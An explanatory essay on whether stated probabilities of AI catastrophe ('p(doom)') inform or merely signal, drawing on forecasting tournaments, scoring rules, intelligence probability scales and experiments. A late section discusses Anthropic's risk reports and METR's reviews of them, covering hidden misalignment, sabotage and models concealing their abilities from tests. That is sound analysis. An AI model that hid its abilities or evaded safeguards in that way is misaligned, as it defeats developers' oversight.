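# Do numeric probability estimates of AI catastrophe improve reasoning or only signal it?

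## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe claims

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability, such as 1%, 10% or 50%, that AI will cause a catastrophe. This number is informally called "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Scientists, company heads, journalists and podcast guests have given estimates ranging from 0% to more than 99%. Defenders think a number makes a vague worry definite enough to examine. Critics think it makes a guess look like a measurement, and that people state it mostly to show which side they are on.

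Probability estimates of AI catastrophe reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned on X that AI could kill everyone. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend), backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. How to interpret Hubinger's estimate depends on what a probability means for an event that can happen at most once.

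### A degree of belief about a single event

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. Suppose a woman walking to the station thinks, from the distance and the time, that she has an 80% chance of catching the 8:15. That train leaves only once, and she will either catch it or miss it. A neighbour who has just heard that the line is closed would say 0%, and both of them could be reasoning well. One way to interpret these numbers is through betting. At 80%, the woman should think 80 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if she catches the train.

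If someone estimates an 80% chance of catching a train and then misses it, the estimate was not necessarily wrong, because it left a one-in-five chance of missing it. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. It can still favour one forecast over another, though often by very little. If one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 10% and another gives it 1%, they give survival probabilities of 90% and 99%. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after extinction, and survival would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

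### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters get around this difficulty by looking at many cases together. If about 70 in every 100 events to which a forecaster gave 70% happened, the forecaster has good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match frequencies. If only 50 happened, the forecaster was overconfident. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

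Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Scores that compare each forecast with its own outcome reward both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. One such score, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

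The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With a minus sign in front, lower is better, so a 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic and Brier scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.25.

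The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters a good deal for rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% probability, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 9.2. The logarithmic score penalizes the lower forecast substantially more, and it would give a forecast of exactly zero an infinite penalty.

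None of these methods works without outcomes. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague pundits accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is about the death of all humans. People who state a p(doom) often skip the earlier steps too, naming neither a measure nor a deadline.

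### What "doom" leaves open

The term "p(doom)" began as forum shorthand. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI. A year later Tyler used it again while arguing that an organisation that raises money to save the world is a poor place to ask about "p(DOOM)", so suspicion about the motives behind the number dates back almost to the term's first use. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published dialogue in late 2021. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it spread to journalists and executives, who mostly used it without defining it.

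Definitions of "doom" differ most in severity. Some people expect AI to kill all but a few thousand people, yet report a p(doom) near zero because they take "doom" to mean extinction. Others count a future in which everyone lives but humans have permanently lost control. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. A headline could have given either figure as his p(doom).

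Estimates can also change meaning when people repeat them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presented this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The institute specializes in forecasting, which suggests that this mistake is easy to make.

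The severity of the event alone can greatly change an estimate. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and 2% to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then. The word "catastrophic" can describe events across much of that range of severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual, but in that study a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of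 $100 billion.

The dates attached to estimates can also change when people repeat them. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", and Hubinger, in a reply that began by calling Coxon correct, wrote of the next decade. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later gave the same 10% as a forecast for 2030. If the danger were spread evenly over the years, a 10% chance within ten years would mean about 4% within four, so the paraphrase more than doubled the implied probability by 2030.

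Some estimates are conditional. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, gave 50% in October 2026, on the assumption that someone builds artificial superintelligence. That figure is not comparable with one that allows for superintelligence never arriving. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence would carry a 40% risk of extinction, but one thinks it 50% likely to arrive this century and the other 5%. Their overall estimates of extinction from superintelligence are 20% and 2%, and the gap comes entirely from their disagreement about the pace of technology. Estimates also differ in whether they assume that governments and companies will react to the danger or carry on as they are, and people rarely mention which they assumed.

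### The 2022 tournament and the estimates of 2026

The best-known attempt to ask the question properly is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects, or superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The figures look transposed, since 89 superforecasters completed the pre-tournament survey, which would leave 80 experts.

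Participants forecast and debated 172 questions in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so they also asked participants to predict one another's answers, as a possible early sign of who is reliable. The organisers defined the events in advance. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 alive.

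The median AI expert put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, citing *The Economist*, gives medians of 12% for experts and 2.1% for superforecasters for an AI-caused catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts put extinction from any cause at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, and that the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was widest on AI.

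In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. They think this would be odd if participants were weighing evidence evenly, but less odd if people look for confirmation when an embarrassing result is a more remote prospect. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

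These estimates were made in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the expert group was unusual. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which extinction risk is a central concern. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve was unrelated to views on long-term risk, so the early results do not settle which group to believe.

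The closest successors, both from 2026, use the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. One is the expert panel already mentioned, and the other is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard where the institute publishes the median forecast of four leading language models. The institute argues that these forecasts deserve attention because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July 2026.

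| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Language models on AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The figures for 2100 should be compared with the tournament's 12% and 2.1% for catastrophe, not its 3% and 0.38% for extinction. The panels drew on different people, so the fall from 12% to 5% could have occurred without any expert becoming less worried as AI advanced. The language models' figures also obscure some variation, since the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

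Publicly stated estimates are much higher. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20% for extinction, and Elon Musk at up to 20%. In a more recent BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that 30% within five years "in some circles is not an extreme position". Some of the disagreement is real, because loose definitions cannot explain all of it. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, a worse event in less time than the panel's catastrophe by 2050, yet it is at least twice the median expert's estimate for that catastrophe in a world of rapid progress.

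### Four tests

People can state a number for reasons that have little to do with the future. Harford mentions small talk, attention and reputation, along with better decisions. A statement works as a signal when people make it or take it mainly as evidence about the speaker, such as the speaker's allegiance or seriousness. Signals can still be informative. When the head of alignment research at a leading company says 10%, listeners learn that an insider is alarmed, even if the figure that person has in mind is really 5% or 20%. The important charge is that the numbers *only* signal, and it divides into four questions that evidence can answer separately.

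Giving a number may sharpen a person's thinking, because probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Extinction cannot be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it, and the risk by 2050 cannot exceed the risk by 2100. Someone who works out a number may find that their estimates contradict each other and have to revise them. If the number is only a signal, it will stay at 10% when the question changes from extinction to loss of control, when the period changes from ten years to a hundred, or when the arguments behind it change.

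A stated probability informs hearers better than words like "serious risk" if it gives them a more accurate idea of what the speaker expects. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) doubts that it does. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from an engineer take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear odds they would never accept when boarding an aircraft. If the number is purely a signal, hearers learn which camp the speaker belongs to but nothing more exact about what the speaker expects to happen.

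Whether anyone can check a stated probability depends on the event, the date and the condition, and on having outcomes to score before it is too late. AIRO's designers try to get such outcomes by also asking about much smaller harms, which people can observe and count. A probability cannot be checked in time if nothing that could happen in the next several years would count against it and the person who gave it will not commit to any shorter-term forecast that follows from the same beliefs.

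Decisions are the hardest case, because a number can accompany a choice without affecting it. Gowers joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute without having settled on a probability, precisely because he did not know how worried to be. His argument for the institute does use a number: if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. But that result depends on the size of the reduction and is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or at 30%, so a disagreement over p(doom) would not change it. An estimate matters to a decision when a regulator or a company would act differently at 1% than at 10%; otherwise, it is stated for the audience.

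## What is lost when a probability is put into words

The value of numeric probabilities depends partly on how well phrases such as "unlikely" or "a serious risk" convey the same judgement. The best-known failure of such a phrase dates from 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves, the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, but in their report to Kennedy they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable.

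Other officials disagreed about the phrase too. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, writes that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recalled reading it as a warning, while David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers. Much of this testimony dates from after the invasion collapsed, when nobody wanted to have supported it, and Gray gave the 30% figure in an interview about fifteen years later. Even a clear 30% might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara said he had known that the chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, but had believed the United States would get no better opportunity to remove Castro.

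Fifty years later, Barack Obama did ask for numbers when intelligence analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden unit gave 95%, the agency's deputy director gave 60%, and teams whose job was to argue against the theory went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". He learned from the numbers that his advisers disagreed, which was more than Kennedy learned from "a fair chance", but he still didn't know how to weigh one adviser against another.

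### Kent's proposal and the official scales

Sherman Kent, who helped to found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had met the same problem in 1951, ten years before the Bay of Pigs, when his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled telling a State Department official that he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had approved the same wording while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

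Kent's essay opens with an officer describing a reconnaissance photograph. He reports a new airfield, which is close to a plain fact, then says that it is "almost certainly" military and that it is "possible" the country will lengthen the runways. "Possible" rules out only a probability of zero, so the listener learns almost nothing about the odds. Kent wanted analysts to choose from five phrases between impossibility and certainty: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for about 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for about 30% and "almost certainly not" for about 7%. Each had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points, so some probabilities, such as 15%, had no phrase.

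Kent divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", who welcomed his efforts to quantify judgments, and "poets", who did not. The poets won for several decades, and the CIA conceded in a note later attached to the essay that Kent's efforts "did not prevail". Yet the agency had evidence of the problem. A survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

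In 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, ranked its probability phrases from least to most likely but gave them no numerical values, explaining that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later assigned a numerical range to each of seven phrases. British Defence Intelligence used a different range for every phrase its list shared with the American one, and its list had no phrase for some probabilities, such as 87%.

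Neither organisation had tested its list on readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace each phrase. They compared the answers with those of 27 British analysts who had done a similar task. The last two columns of the table give the average of the probabilities analysts thought best fitted each phrase.

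| Phrase | US scale | British scale | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | under 10% | 23% | 17% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | none | 19% | 18% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | 31% | 28% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | none | 48% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | 69% | 74% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | 83% | 83% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | over 90% | 84% | 89% |

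The analysts' interpretations match the US scale well in the middle but poorly at the ends. "Remote" is supposed to mean 1% to 5%, but analysts on average put it at around 20%, and the Canadians placed it slightly higher than "very unlikely". Ho and colleagues concluded that analysts use the two terms as synonyms. The averages exaggerate the problem. Answers for "remote" varied enormously, so a few very high ones may have pulled the average up, and analysts had to answer in steps of ten, so nobody could choose 3%. Still, only 53% of the British analysts' judgments fell inside the US ranges and 56% inside the British ones, compared with 79% for a scale that Ho and colleagues built from the Canadian answers.

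Official writing often uses phrases that are vaguer than any of these. "We judge" and "we assess" mean little more than that the writer thinks a statement is more likely true than false. Other reports give "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence, which properly describes how well founded an estimate is. Most people, for example, would put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 50% and have high confidence in that figure. Friedman and colleagues point out that the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election included a guide to seven bands of probability words but used none of those words in its key judgments. The agencies gave levels of confidence instead, and a reader could easily have taken "high confidence" to mean "very probable".

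### Readers with the scale in front of them

Readers often misinterpret probability words even when a published scale defines them. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) define "very likely" as more than 90%, "likely" as more than 66%, "unlikely" as less than 33% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. Ho and colleagues used data from British and Australian volunteers who had read eight sentences from an IPCC report, with the conversion table available, and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the IPCC's ranges. The volunteers took the extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. American volunteers who saw the phrases in isolation took "very likely" to mean anything above about 65% or 75%.

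Ho and colleagues propose redefining the phrases to match how people already use them. Scales derived from the American answers were an improvement, but still captured only 41% to 50% of the British and Australian estimates. The method also makes rare disasters harder to describe. If "very unlikely" comes to mean anything up to 15%, because that is what readers assume, a writer who means 1% has no phrase left for it. When Ho and colleagues tried dropping "remote chance" and "almost certainly" from the intelligence scale, analysts' interpretations of the remaining phrases matched the official ranges much better. They add that the very low and very high probabilities this leaves out can matter a great deal to the people making decisions.

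Readers are more likely to interpret a probability phrase as intended when the numeric range is printed next to it. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the phrases on the US scale. Some participants saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Others could see it by hovering over the phrase or by opening a table in a new window, and a control group had no guide. With the range in brackets, 66% of interpretations agreed with the official scale, compared with 32% in the control group. The other two formats made little difference. This fits the IPCC result, since those readers also had to consult a separate table.

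Even then, a third of the interpretations fell outside the range printed in the sentence, so numbers don't remove every misunderstanding. A reader may take "10%" to mean exactly 10%, about 10%, at least 10% or at most 10%. People also interpret probability phrases in ways that suit what they already believe. David Budescu and colleagues found that readings of climate statements varied with the reader's politics and attitude to the environment. "Unlikely" may also suggest different probabilities for a side effect of an ordinary painkiller and a side effect of an experimental treatment for a fatal disease. Someone who hears that an AI catastrophe is "unlikely" has no experience of similar events to help them interpret the word.

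People nevertheless prefer to express uncertainty in words, partly because words come more naturally and partly because a number can suggest precision the speaker doesn't have. A less respectable reason is that numbers, as Ho and colleagues note, can make errors easier to expose. A general who writes "a fair chance" can defend the phrase after either outcome, and Gray and Shoup show that two people can defend it by reading it in opposite ways.

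### What rounding does to accuracy

These experiments don't test whether the extra detail in a number is informative. If an analyst's 62% is no more informative than "likely", replacing it with the word loses nothing and may remove a false impression of accuracy. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal made this objection when he asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from "greater conviction". Friedman and colleagues tested it by making a large number of real forecasts less precise and measuring how much accuracy they lost.

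Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The study used 888,328 forecasts from 2011 to 2015 on 380 questions, by 1,832 people who had each made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the verbal band it fell in and recalculated the Brier score. With three equal bands, for instance, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They used two bands to represent phrases like "we judge", three for levels of confidence and seven for the verbal scales. They compared scores question by question, because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

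| Average increase in Brier score | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Seven official US bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained people working in teams | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

Using the official scale makes most forecasters only slightly less accurate. Friedman and colleagues write that coarse language "consistently" sacrifices accuracy, and statistically they are right, since the 0.7% loss is very unlikely to be chance. But that loss raises an average Brier score of 0.153 by only about 0.001. An agency that makes its analysts follow the seven official bands loses almost no accuracy on typical questions, provided that its readers know what the bands are, but it loses a lot if it lets analysts write "we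 judge" instead.

Vague language reduces accuracy mainly for the best forecasters, although the 562% needs careful interpretation. Superforecasters often gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% and were usually right, so their Brier scores on many questions were tiny, and even a modest increase was a huge percentage. Their median loss was 142% with two bands and 1.7% with the official seven.

If an event has a real chance p and a forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is unavoidable. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. If the real chance is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% can expect a score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The lowest of seven equal bands runs from 0% to 14.3%, so rounding to its midpoint moves the forecast to 7.1% and the expected score to 0.0196 + 0.0514² = 0.0222, which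 is 13% worse. With three bands, the forecast becomes 16.7% and the score 0.0411. With two, the forecast becomes 25% and the score 0.0725, nearly four times the original. The official "remote" band runs only from 1% to 5%, so its midpoint is 3% and the score barely changes, to 0.0197. The official scale does well because its bands are narrow at the ends, where good forecasters need them.

This calculation assumes that the reader takes "remote" to mean 3%. If the reader instead takes it to mean 17%, the average among the British analysts, the expected score becomes 0.0196 + 0.15² = 0.0421, more than double. Rounding to the official band added 0.0001, while misunderstanding the phrase added 0.0225, which is 225 times as much. So the strongest argument for numbers, at least on ordinary questions, is that readers misunderstand the words.

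Precision did not help every forecaster. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts below 15% or above 85% to the midpoints of the outer bands in the seven-band equal scale, the median score across questions improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic score. Rounding helped because many people who gave extreme forecasts, such as 1%, were overconfident. The same rounding made superforecasters' median Brier score 32% worse.

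Kent's division between mathematicians and poets mattered less than he might have expected. After accounting for forecasting accuracy, numeracy and education did not predict who could make fine distinctions, but an hour of training in probability and working in a team did. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bands. The study's regressions imply only three or four for an average forecaster outside that group, although this measure also rises with the number of forecasts someone has made, because small losses of accuracy become easier to detect.

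The study has limits that matter for AI risk. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. The results held for both the shorter and the longer forecasts in the data, but even the longest were far short of a forecast for 2050 or 2100. The participants were also volunteers rather than a representative group of analysts. Everyone gave a number, which the researchers later rounded, and nobody was randomly assigned to use words or numbers, so the study can't show whether having to choose a number makes people think more carefully. Friedman and colleagues had a good reason for this design, because they couldn't score "high confidence" without first deciding whether it means 70% or 90%.

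### Where the scale runs out

Estimates of AI catastrophe cluster at the low end of the scale. The 2022 tournament's medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A US intelligence analyst would call the experts' figure "remote". The superforecasters' figure is below 1%, where the official scale starts, but there is no phrase for anything lower, and Friedman and colleagues put forecasts down to 0% in the same band. Both groups would therefore have told a reader that extinction was a remote possibility, and the reader would not have known that their estimates differed by a factor of eight or that they had argued about it for months.

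This loss barely changes the Brier score. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% were right and a reader took "remote" to mean 3%, the expected score would rise by only 0.0007. That is an 18% increase, while the expected logarithmic score would rise by 75%. For an event that could kill everyone, the ratio between the two estimates matters more than the difference of 2.6 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, 0.38% means roughly 30 million expected deaths and 3% means 240 million. The official scale's small average loss of accuracy is therefore reassuring for forecasts of elections and nuclear tests, but much less so for forecasts of extinction.

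The difference between 0.38% and 3% may not reflect real knowledge about the future. The rounding study provides almost no evidence on this, because about three quarters of its forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and 19% of them were exactly 0% or 100%. When Friedman and colleagues applied the logarithmic score, they had to replace every 0% with 1% to avoid infinite penalties, which removed any distinction below 1%. So nobody has shown that people can reliably tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one. But numbers still show a reader whether two groups disagree, even if both are guessing.

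The US scale also makes some alarming estimates sound calm. A 12% chance of human extinction within ten years would satisfy Hubinger's "above 10%", but the scale would label it "very unlikely". That label is correct by the scale's definitions, which cover only how likely an event is, but in ordinary speech people mix this with how bad it would be. Hardly anyone would call a 12% chance of dying in surgery "very unlikely", because the phrase sounds reassuring. "A serious risk" could describe 12%, 1% or 0.1% if the harm were great enough. A writer who wants to keep the probability separate from the warning needs a number, or at least a scale designed for rare events.

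European guidelines for medicine leaflets use such a scale, with bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. A side effect is "common" if it affects 1% to 10% of patients, "uncommon" from 0.1% to 1%, and "rare" from 0.01% to 0.1%. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates would fall in different bands on this scale. But the words would suit extinction risk poorly, because a 3% chance of extinction would be labelled "common", and Ho and colleagues report that patients did not understand the terms as the guideline intended. The tenfold bands would still be useful, but they would need their numbers printed beside them.

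### "Low" risk at Anthropic

AI companies face this choice when they report on their own systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, assessed the danger that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, explains "very low" in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models did not pose a "significant" risk. The quotation specifies what kind of event Anthropic had in mind, but it describes the probability with another vague word.

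By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Without a numeric range for each rating, readers can't tell how much the company's estimate rose. It might have just crossed the boundary between ratings, which would make the incidents minor evidence, or it might have risen tenfold, which would make them very strong evidence.

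In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models. For each type of misalignment, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm would follow, and how likely the company is to prevent that harm. This is a calculation in outline, but the report states its main steps in words. It rates severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report rates mitigation of catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely".

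Words can't be multiplied, so a reader who wants to check the result has to supply numbers. On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. "Somewhat likely" isn't on that scale, but if it means the same as "likely", safeguards would contain the model 55% to 80% of the time and fail 20% to 45% of the time. Together these give a 1% to 9% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment and that safeguards would not contain it, before allowing for the chance that it never attempts anything catastrophic. Few people would call a 9% chance of that low. Anthropic presumably means a lower probability by "very unlikely" than an intelligence analyst does, but the result depends heavily on how much lower.

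The "very unlikely" rating combines several weaker ones. Anthropic judges that its experience with earlier models and its own tests for misalignment each show the problem to be "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, and an examination of how the current models were trained, each make it "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are reasonably independent. These are partly dependent, because the experience with earlier models and the tests on current ones both rely on models being unable to hide what they can do. If each piece had a number, a critic could work out how much the conclusion weakens if that shared assumption is wrong, instead of only being able to say that the conclusion seems too confident.

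In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR thus thought the risk was probably low but considered the evidence for that poor, which is the distinction between probability and confidence that the election report blurred. A headline that METR agreed with "low" would be accurate but would leave out the more worrying half of the review. METR and Anthropic may also mean different probabilities by "low", just as Kent's colleagues had agreed on "a serious possibility" while privately meaning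 anything from 20% to 80%.

A second review shows how a more definite standard can help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was "low", but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could compare the models with that threshold and say where it might differ from Anthropic. But the two could agree that the risk was "low" without finding out whether they meant the same thing by the word.

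A reasonable defence of vague ratings is that nobody knows enough to do better. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. She also complains that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. The lack of settled methods is a good reason not to publish a figure like 0.7%, but it doesn't prevent a company from giving a wide range. A company that writes "between 0.01% and 1%" admits to a hundredfold uncertainty and still tells a regulator that it would regard 5% as a serious change. Ho and colleagues recommend giving a phrase and a range together when the evidence can't support a number alone. For Anthropic, that would mean writing something like "low (0.1% to 1%)" each time the rating appears,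 so that METR could dispute the range as well as the evidence.

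## What numbers do to the people who give and hear them

Critics of numeric probabilities argue that a number makes a guess look rigorous, so people who hear it act too readily on weak evidence. They also argue that numbers are like a second language for most people, whose judgments are worse when they have to give a number than when they can answer in words. The rounding study tested neither claim. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, turned both claims into testable predictions. They surveyed 407 national security officials on advanced military courses, most of them US officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

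### Deciding with numbers

If numbers create false rigour, people who hear them might back risky actions more often, react more strongly to good and bad odds alike, or see less need to wait for more information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested for all three effects using scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. In the hostage scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, and intelligence analysts have traced them to a compound in Manbij, Syria. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, that special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if so, and that there was an "even chance" of US casualties. The others read 65%, 80% and 50% instead. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the mission and their support for waiting for more information.

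None of the three effects appeared. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Online participants, who rated all three scenarios, were on average 0.45 points less supportive with numbers. The other 208 officials also rated all three, but their support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. On the same version of the hostage scenario, however, their support fell by 0.92, close to the drop in the other two groups. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from the hostage scenario.

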